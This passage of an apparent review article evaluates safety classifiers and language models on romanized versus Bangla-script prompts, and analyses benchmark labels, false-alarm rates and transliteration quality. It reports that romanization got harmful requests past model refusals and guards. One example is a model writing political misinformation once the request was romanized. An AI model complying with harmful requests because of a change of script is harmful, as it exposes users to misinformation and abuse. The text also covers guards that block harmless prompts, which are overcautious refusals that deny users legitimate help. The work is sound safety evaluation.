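The other four models answered offensive prompts about as well in romanized form as in Bangla script, with differences of less than 4 points, so they could evidently still read most of the text. Yet with romanized prompts, all four complied with more of the harmful requests, by 3 to 9 points, and three labelled many more unsafe prompts as safe. The main problem for these models seems to be that they fail to flag unsafe prompts. For example, GPT-4.1 mini refused a request for political misinformation in Bangla script but fulfilled the same request in romanized form,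 which it must have understood to do so.

Romanization made four of the six models more compliant with harmful requests, while the other two complied less because they no longer understood the requests. These changes offset each other, so average compliance only went from 35.8% to 34.0%.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern in other languages, where low refusal rates sometimes came with incoherent answers.

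Khullar and colleagues tried to isolate cases where a model understood a message but failed to act on it. They kept only the translated medical prompts whose meaning the model had adequately grasped in both scripts, as judged by a second model that read the first model's reasoning. On these prompts, weighted F1 was 74.8% in native script, level with English, but 70.9% in romanized form. Restricting the test to understood messages therefore removed the gap between English and native script, but only part of the gap between native and romanized script. The study doesn't cover Bangla, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what it understood.

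It remains unclear why the guards miss these prompts, because a "safe" verdict doesn't show whether the guard understood the prompt. Researchers could ask the underlying language models to translate the missed prompts into English. If Qwen2.5 accurately translated most of the prompts that PolyGuard missed, the misses would be due more to safety training than to trouble understanding the prompts.

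The compliance figures need some caution. The two judges agreed on whether a model had complied for only 48.2% of the answers, partly because they treated partial or redirecting answers differently. They agreed on whether an answer was appropriate for 81.9%. "Complied" also covers more than giving material or direct help, which models did in 5% to 22% of answers to harmful and severe requests, depending on the model and the written form. Kabir and colleagues don't say whether the judges saw each prompt in Bangla script or romanized, and a judge could misread romanized text too.

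### Uncertain labels

The labels are the weakest part of the benchmark. Applying one rule to a whole category mislabels any prompt that doesn't fit. This is a particular concern for XSafety, whose prompts are designed to test whether a model will write something unsafe, so a prompt can itself be innocuous. Kumar and colleagues noticed innocuous prompts in both XSafety and MultiJail and had GPT-4o relabel them before using them to test PolyGuard. Kabir and colleagues instead treated every prompt from these two datasets as unsafe. Those prompts make up 583 of the benchmark's 1,351 unsafe prompts, or 43%.

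The rules are also inconsistent. Prompts about discrimination count as "harmful" if they come from MultiJail but "offensive" if they come from IndicSafe. This affects the scores for the four labels but not the miss rate, because both labels count as unsafe.

The two tests also treat "offensive" prompts inconsistently. The classification test counts it as an error if a guard passes one, but the test of answers counts helping as the right response. Leaving these prompts out hardly changes the results. On harmful and severe prompts alone, PolyGuard's miss rate rose from 31% to 57% and IndicGuard's from 28% to 61%.

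Mislabelled prompts make the absolute miss rates unreliable but affect the paired comparison much less. Suppose 300 of the 1,351 "unsafe" prompts are harmless and PolyGuard correctly passes all of them in both scripts. The first row of the table shows the published results, and the second shows the results without those 300 prompts.

| | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, romanized | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
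| All 1,351 prompts | 442 (33%) | 816 (60%) | 28 points |
| 1,051 truly unsafe prompts | 142 (14%) | 516 (49%) | 36 points |

PolyGuard's true miss rate in Bangla script would be less than half the published figure, but romanization would still add 374 misses. Both forms of a prompt carry the same mistaken label, so the error affects the comparison only when PolyGuard's verdict changes between scripts. If romanization made PolyGuard stop flagging harmless prompts that had been mislabeled unsafe, some of the extra misses would be correct verdicts. That is unlikely to explain much of the increase, because PolyGuard's false-alarm rate on the safe prompts went up.

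More than four-fifths of the safe prompts used to measure false alarms are product complaints, which are easy to recognize as harmless. The language models labelled 99% of these complaints correctly even in romanized form. Judging by the scores for each source, they wrongly flagged about 6% of the other 122 safe prompts. A fairer test would include many more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

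Published results don't fill this gap for IndicGuard. Bramhecha and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0% on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that tests for overcautious refusals. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, but their other figures for that test match a set with one safe prompt and 449 unsafe ones. The 10.6% rate that Kabir and colleagues found in Bangla script is more informative.

### Machine spelling and prompts written in Bangla

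No Bangla speaker checked the romanized prompts. If the transliteration model garbled some words, the guards missed prompts that a person would also have struggled to read, and the benchmark overstates the effect of Latin letters. But machine spelling is more regular than people's, so real messages could be harder for the guards to classify than anything in the test. Kabir and colleagues point out that even these controlled changes of form reduced safety.

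Even a perfect transliteration loses information, because Bangla script distinguishes long vowels from short ones and has three letters that people commonly romanize as *s*. Kabir and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity led some models to answer a different question from the one in the prompt.

The effect of romanization also depended on how people wrote the original prompts. Romanization reduced the share of appropriate answers by 19 percentage points on MultiJail, 12 on XSafety and 10 on IndicSafe and LinguaSafe. On BanglaSafe, whose prompts were written in Bangla, the share fell only from 53.9% to 53.1%. The language models already did badly on these prompts in Bangla script, labeling only 9.0% of them correctly. This result is less certain than the overall one because BanglaSafe supplied just 108 of the test prompts, but it suggests that for harms specific to Bangladesh, converting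 romanized messages back to Bangla script would leave most of the problem unsolved.

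## Classifiers trained for romanized Bangla

Two teams have trained safety classifiers on romanized Bangla. Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned one, also called BanglaShield, on the BanglaShield prompts. It missed 0.4% of the unsafe romanized prompts in their test, while the three guard models missed 52% to 63%. *BanglaVeilGuard* describes a much simpler classifier, which missed about 7% of the unsafe romanized prompts in its own smaller test. Both classifiers appear to flag roughly a fifth or more of harmless prompts as unsafe when BanglaShield's easiest test items are excluded.

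### How BanglaShield learned three written forms

BanglaShield is a fine-tuned version of MuRIL, an encoder with 237 million parameters, about a thirtieth of PolyGuard's size. In *MuRIL*, Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues (2021) pretrained the encoder on English and 16 Indian languages with two tasks. In one, the model predicts words hidden from a text. In the other, it is given two versions of the same text, with words hidden in both, and can use each version to fill the gaps in the other. Some pairs match a text with its English translation, and others match a native-script text with its romanized form. If the pair is "কীভাবে সহায়তা চাইব?" and "kibhabe sohayota chaibo?" ("How do I ask for help?") and "sohayota" is hidden, the model can predict it from সহায়তা.

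This exercise should teach the model that the two spellings are the same word, but MuRIL's pretraining data had far less romanized Bangla (about 27 million tokens) than ordinary Bangla-script text (nearly 400 million). A program had romanized almost all of the 27 million tokens from Wikipedia. People had romanized only 0.12 million, less than half a percent of the romanized text.

Kabir and colleagues fine-tuned MuRIL on 7,172 prompts, each in Bangla script, romanized and code-mixed form, for a total of 21,516 training examples. They kept all three versions of a prompt in the same split, so the classifier never trained on another version of a test prompt. They trained it for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on a separate validation set.

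| | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaShield, macro-F1 over four labels | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| Best language model, macro-F1 | 43.9 | 42.2 | 41.6 |
| BanglaShield, miss rate | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| BanglaShield, unsafe prompts given too mild a label | 8.9% | 7.7% | 12.1% |

BanglaShield outperformed the language models partly because it was trained on thousands of examples labeled under the team's rules, while the language models were given only the names of the four labels. It was still less accurate on romanized text than on Bangla script. It got 6.2% of the test prompts right in Bangla script but wrong in romanized form, and 3.2% the other way round. Most of the added errors were about how harmful a prompt was, and the miss rate doesn't count those.

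### Training on one script at a time

The team also trained three copies of the classifier, each on one written form, and tested every copy on all three forms. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
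| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The copy trained on Bangla script lost 48 points when the same test prompts were in Latin letters, and the copy trained on romanized text lost 36 points when they were in Bangla script. The prompts and labels were identical, so the script must have caused the drops. Training transferred well between Bangla script and code-mixed text because the code-mixed prompts are mostly in Bangla script.

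The copy trained on Bangla script applied some of what it had learned to romanized prompts. It labelled 43.3% of them correctly, compared with 34.1% for always answering "safe", and its macro-F1 of 39.4 was above the language models' average of 30.7. It is still too inaccurate to use as a filter for romanized messages, and the published results don't show how many of its errors were unsafe prompts labelled safe.

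MuRIL's pretraining therefore let it learn from both forms of Bangla but did not link them. After training on 7,172 romanized examples, the model scored 80.2 on romanized prompts, so it could evidently learn from Latin-letter Bangla. But what it learned about harm in one script mostly did not transfer to the other. One plausible reason is that the pairing exercise only requires the model to match words when it has both versions of a text as input. A safety classifier receives only one version and bases its verdict on a summary of the whole prompt, and the exercise does not force the summaries of the two versions to be alike. Ten passes through training data in a single script could then have tied the labels even more closely to that script's tokens.

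MuRIL's own test results suggest that the link was weak before any fine-tuning. When Khanuja and colleagues used it to match Bangla sentences with their English translations, it found the right translation for 20.2% of sentences in Bangla script and 8.1% of romanized ones. The same program romanized both these sentences and the pretraining text, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain the gap.

Kabir and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with an encoder that lacked transliterated pretraining, but the Kharagpur group behind *HateCheckHIn* had run a similar experiment four years earlier. For *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali*, Das, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) collected 5,071 tweets in Bangla script and 5,107 in romanized Bangla, often mixed with English, and had annotators label them hateful, offensive or normal. They trained four encoders on the Bangla-script tweets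 and tested them on the romanized ones, first with no romanized training examples and then with a few from each class. The last column shows results for encoders trained only on the full romanized training set, about 3,600 tweets.

| Encoder | No romanized examples | 32 per class | 64 per class | 128 per class | Full romanized set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | 0.269 | 0.507 | 0.671 | 0.751 | 0.788 |
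| mBERT | 0.390 | 0.530 | 0.655 | 0.692 | 0.789 |
| XLM-R | 0.230 | 0.456 | 0.570 | 0.668 | 0.805 |
| IndicBERT | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.355 | 0.462 | 0.793 |

With no romanized examples, MuRIL's macro-F1 was 0.269, compared with about 0.22 for always answering "normal". mBERT did better than MuRIL, even though its pretraining included no transliterated text. After training on 128 romanized tweets from each class, 384 in all, MuRIL led the other three models and was within 4 points of its score with the full romanized set. Pretraining on transliterated text seems to help a classifier learn a second script quickly, but the classifier still needs some labelled examples in that script.

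The tweets in the two scripts came from different searches and cover different topics, which may explain part of the initial failure. The BanglaShield prompts don't have that problem, but a machine generated their spellings. Transfer was poor in both experiments, and neither has the other's main weakness, so the finding is fairly secure.

A platform that already has a Bangla-script classifier could therefore recover most of the loss with a few hundred labelled romanized posts. Training on both scripts together raised MuRIL's score on the tweets by about a point in each script. For BanglaShield, pooling the three forms added 4 points on romanized prompts, but the pooled version also had three times as many training examples, which may account for some of the gain. The team concluded that a stable classifier needs romanized text plus at least one of the other two forms, but it didn't test any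 pair of forms.

Training on romanized text doesn't remove the whole gap. BanglaShield's classifier trained on romanized text scored 7 points below the one trained on Bangla script, with each tested on the script it was trained on. *5-Dialects-BN* reports a similar result for other tasks, including translation into English. Models fine-tuned separately for each script still did worse on romanized dialect text, which the team attributes partly to romanization merging sounds that Bangla script distinguishes. BanglaShield's gap could also arise because MuRIL was pretrained on much less romanized Bangla than Bangla-script text.

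### What a miss rate of 0.4% leaves out

The test has 1,351 unsafe prompts, so a miss rate of 0.4% means five or six misses. Kabir and colleagues give false-alarm rates for the language models and guards but not for BanglaShield.

The safe prompts make the miss rate easy to lower. Of the 698 in the test, 576 are shopping complaints written with ten templates that also appear in the training data. BanglaShield classified all 576 correctly. A rule that passed anything resembling these complaints and flagged everything else would have a miss rate of 0%, lower than BanglaShield's, without assessing whether a prompt is harmful. It would wrongly flag the other 122 safe prompts, for a false-alarm rate of 17%.

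BanglaShield's false alarms can be inferred from its published F1 on the safe class, 97.9%. The team didn't report the result of this calculation. Let *x* be the number of safe romanized prompts that the classifier flagged, and assume five misses:

1. It correctly labelled 698 − *x* prompts safe.
2. It labelled 698 − *x* + 5 prompts safe in total, including the five misses.
3. F1 is twice the first number divided by the sum of the second number and the 698 truly safe prompts: 0.979 = 2 × (698 − *x*) ÷ (1,401 − *x*).
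4. Solving for *x* gives about 24. With six misses it would be 23.

None of the 24 false alarms can be shopping complaints, so they are all among the other 122 safe prompts. The false-alarm rate for those 122 is about 20%, compared with 3.4% for all safe prompts. Because the sample is small, the true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 28%. The same calculation for Bangla script gives 16 to 18 false alarms, or 13% to 15%. Romanization may have made BanglaShield slightly more likely to flag safe prompts, as it did to a much greater degree with Llama Guard 3, but a difference of six to eight prompts could be chance.

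BanglaShield let through roughly 98 of the 122 harmless prompts, so it had learned to do more than recognize shopping complaints. Some of the prompts are deliberately ambiguous, and ordinary questions might cause fewer false alarms. Still, the language models flagged only about 6% of the same prompts. If 100 of 10,000 messages were unsafe and BanglaShield flagged about a fifth of the harmless ones, it would catch nearly all 100 but wrongly flag about 1,950 others, so only about one in 20 flagged messages would be unsafe.

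The training data could teach BanglaShield to flag harmless messages about everyday topics. Outside the shopping complaints, 92% of the test prompts are unsafe, and the training prompts come from the same sources in similar proportions. Greetings and homework questions resemble neither the complaints nor the harmful requests, and the test contains too few such messages to show how BanglaShield would classify them.

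The classifier may also have learned to recognize which source a prompt came from. Its accuracy on the romanized prompts from BanglaSafe was 86.1%, while the language models averaged 6.8%. But 88 of those 108 prompts are labeled "severe", so a classifier that recognized the collection's style and labeled every prompt in it "severe" would get 81.5%.

Testing on a different collection would expose this kind of shortcut, but Kabir and colleagues report no such test. Das and colleagues ran one on Bangla-script posts. Their classifier's macro-F1 was 0.843 on their own tweets and 0.754 on an older Bangla dataset. When they trained it on the older dataset instead, it scored 0.894 there and 0.646 on the tweets.

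### BanglaVeilGuard's several views of a prompt

BanglaVeilGuard scores prompts using logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the totals into probabilities. It has no pretrained language model. To handle varied spellings, it adds several normalized versions of each prompt but keeps the original, whereas the lexical normalization used for Roman Urdu discards the writer's own spelling.

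1. The guard creates four more views of the prompt. One cleans up characters, digits and punctuation. Another adds Bangla-script hints for common romanized words, a third marks which stretches are in which script, and the last replaces common informal spellings with standard ones.
2. It counts runs of three to six letters, single words and word pairs across all the views, giving more weight to those that are rare in the training data. It also records features such as the prompt's length and its share of Latin letters.
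3. It estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe, safe or "safe-sensitive", which means a harmless question on a delicate subject.
4. It refuses the prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 43%. Otherwise it sends the prompt to review if no label has a probability above 55%. In the experiments, review also kept the prompt from reaching the chatbot.

The hints could matter a good deal for romanized text. "Kivabe" and "kibhabe" are both spellings of the Bangla word for "how", but the only run of three or more letters they share is "abe". If the guard's list contains both spellings, each adds the same Bangla word to the features.

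Hassan and Hossain trained the guard on 1,664 prompts and tested it on 354. They took 482 Bangla prompts, mostly from earlier safety benchmarks, and used rules to produce romanized, noisy and mixed versions. The dialect prompts came from a separate collection. The table shows results with the guard placed in front of TigerLLM-1B, a small Bangla chatbot. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and "harmless" includes the safe-sensitive prompts.

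| Written form | Unsafe prompts missed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 3 of 41 | 10 of 30 |
| Romanized | 3 of 41 | 8 of 30 |
| Romanized with English nouns | 2 of 16 | 5 of 15 |
| Bangla script with English nouns | 3 of 23 | 6 of 17 |
| Noisy spelling | 4 of 41 | 13 of 30 |
| Regional dialect | 3 of 42 | 17 of 28 |

The guard did no worse on romanized prompts than on prompts in Bangla script. Its main weakness was that it blocked harmless prompts, 39% of them overall and 61% of those in dialect. With three other chatbots, the share of harmless dialect prompts blocked reached 73%, though on only 15 prompts each.

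Much of this seems to come from the review rule. Suppose the guard gives a prompt a 45% chance of being safe, 30% unsafe and 25% safe-sensitive. "Safe" is the most likely label, but no label exceeds 55%, so the guard stops the prompt. The paper reports that, when tested separately on its own, the guard recognized 88.5% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 20.0% of harmless ones. Those percentages fit 85 of 96 and 18 of 90, a total of 186 prompts, which is fewer than the 354 the paper mentions. Judging by the results with a chatbot that never refused anything itself, adding the review rule would have stopped five more unsafe prompts, for a total of 90, and 20 more harmless ones, for a total of 38.

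The headline claim, that the guard reduced Claude Opus 4.8's unsafe answers from 93.8% to 6.3%, is much less reliable. The scoring program counted any answer to an unsafe prompt as a failure unless it contained a refusal phrase, and many of Claude's answers stopped at a 128-token limit. Hassan and Hossain acknowledge that this limit may have cut off refusals before they were recognizable.

It also isn't clear how much the extra views helped, because the paper doesn't include a version of the guard without them. Training on romanized prompts alone could have produced the even results, as it largely did for BanglaShield. The guard also takes the name of the prompt's written form as an input, so a platform would have to identify the form before using the guard.

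### Machine spelling and human typing

Software romanized the text used to train and test both classifiers, and its spellings differ noticeably from everyday ones. BanglaVeilGuard's rules turned সংবেদনশীল ("sensitive") into "sngbednshil", where a person would more likely type "songbedonshil". Bangla script leaves some vowels unwritten, and the rules didn't supply them. The model that romanized BanglaShield's prompts handled vowels better, but it followed the Bangla letters and wrote the word for "durability" as "sthayitwo". Someone spelling by ear would probably type "sthayitto".

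People also take shortcuts that a transliteration program is unlikely to produce. One tweet in Das and colleagues' collection contains "r koto lobby cholbe", roughly "how much longer will the lobby last". The letter "r" stands for the Bangla word "ar" ("more"), and "lobby" is English.

Kabir and colleagues checked that their romanized prompts contained no Bangla characters and kept the original words in order. *The Invisible Gap*, which tested four language models on writing answers in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, shows how much automatic checks of romanized text can miss. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.790 and 0.786 on an automatic measure of meaning, but native speakers rated them 10.73 and 9.30 out of 12, mainly because GPT-5.5's answers sounded more natural. The automatic measure also gave a perfect score to answers that another model had left in English.

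This is only indirect evidence about BanglaShield. The study doesn't cover Bangla, and writing an answer leaves far more room for unnatural wording than transliterating an existing prompt. Each language had only one rater, who saw 24 responses chosen partly because they looked faulty. Still, the study supports having Bangla speakers read a sample of the romanized prompts, which neither Bangla team reports doing.

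Several collections of naturally typed romanized Bangla exist. In *Offensive Language Identification in Transliterated and Code-Mixed Bangla*, Raihan, Tanmoy and colleagues (2023) built TB-OLID from 5,000 comments from popular Facebook pages in Bangladesh. In *BanTH*, Haider, Shifat and colleagues (2024) labelled 37,350 YouTube comments as hateful or not.

| Dataset | Who romanized it | Task | Best F1 on romanized text |
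|---|---|---|---|
| TB-OLID | Facebook users | Offensive or not | 0.72 |
| BanTH | YouTube users | Hateful or not | 0.77 |
| Das and colleagues | Twitter users | Hateful, offensive or normal | 0.81 |
| BanglaShield | A language model | Four levels of harm in prompts | 0.84 |

BanglaShield has the highest score even though it has the most labels to choose from. The templated complaints helped, and regular spelling may have too, but the tasks differ too much to separate these causes using the table.

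People typed the comments in TB-OLID, but Raihan and colleagues found them by searching for offensive Bangla words that a program had converted to Latin letters. The dataset, like the early Hinglish collections, therefore probably contains too few of the rarer spellings.

Their results also fit poorly with their explanation that most encoders had seen no romanized Bangla in pretraining. XLM-R had seen a little and scored 0.41, while an ordinary English BERT scored 0.71. English words may have helped BERT, since they made up 38% of the words in the mixed comments. But XLM-R was among the best encoders on the other two collections, so its training on TB-OLID probably failed.

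MuRIL has no visible advantage on text typed by people once labelled examples are plentiful. It scored 75.3 on BanTH, behind XLM-R's 77.4, and also trailed XLM-R on the romanized tweets. Its pretraining on machine-romanized Wikipedia may have suited it better to BanglaShield's prompts than to real comments. Haider and colleagues instead used encoders further pretrained on 243,000 real, unlabelled texts in romanized Bangla. This pretraining raised mBERT's score from 75.0 to 77.4 but barely changed XLM-R's.

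Machine-romanized training text can still be useful if its spelling varies, as Benton and colleagues found for language identification. Most of their classifier's improvement over the best earlier system came from varied machine spellings alone, and real web text added only about 3 points of F1. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) instead describes 975,215 Bangla sentences romanized with a fixed table of letters, although the same team added 150,000 samples with more variety for Hindi because formal romanization lacked the variety of real typing. Kabir and colleagues romanized each prompt once. Romanizing each prompt several ways would take little extra work and might prepare BanglaShield better for real messages.

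BanglaShield could first be checked on existing data. The classifier is public, and so are the 2,534 romanized tweets labelled normal in Das and colleagues' collection. Running it on these tweets would give a false-alarm rate for human spelling and for subjects other than shopping. Tweets aren't chatbot prompts, and many of these contain swear words because the team searched for abusive terms, so the rate would probably be higher than for ordinary conversation.
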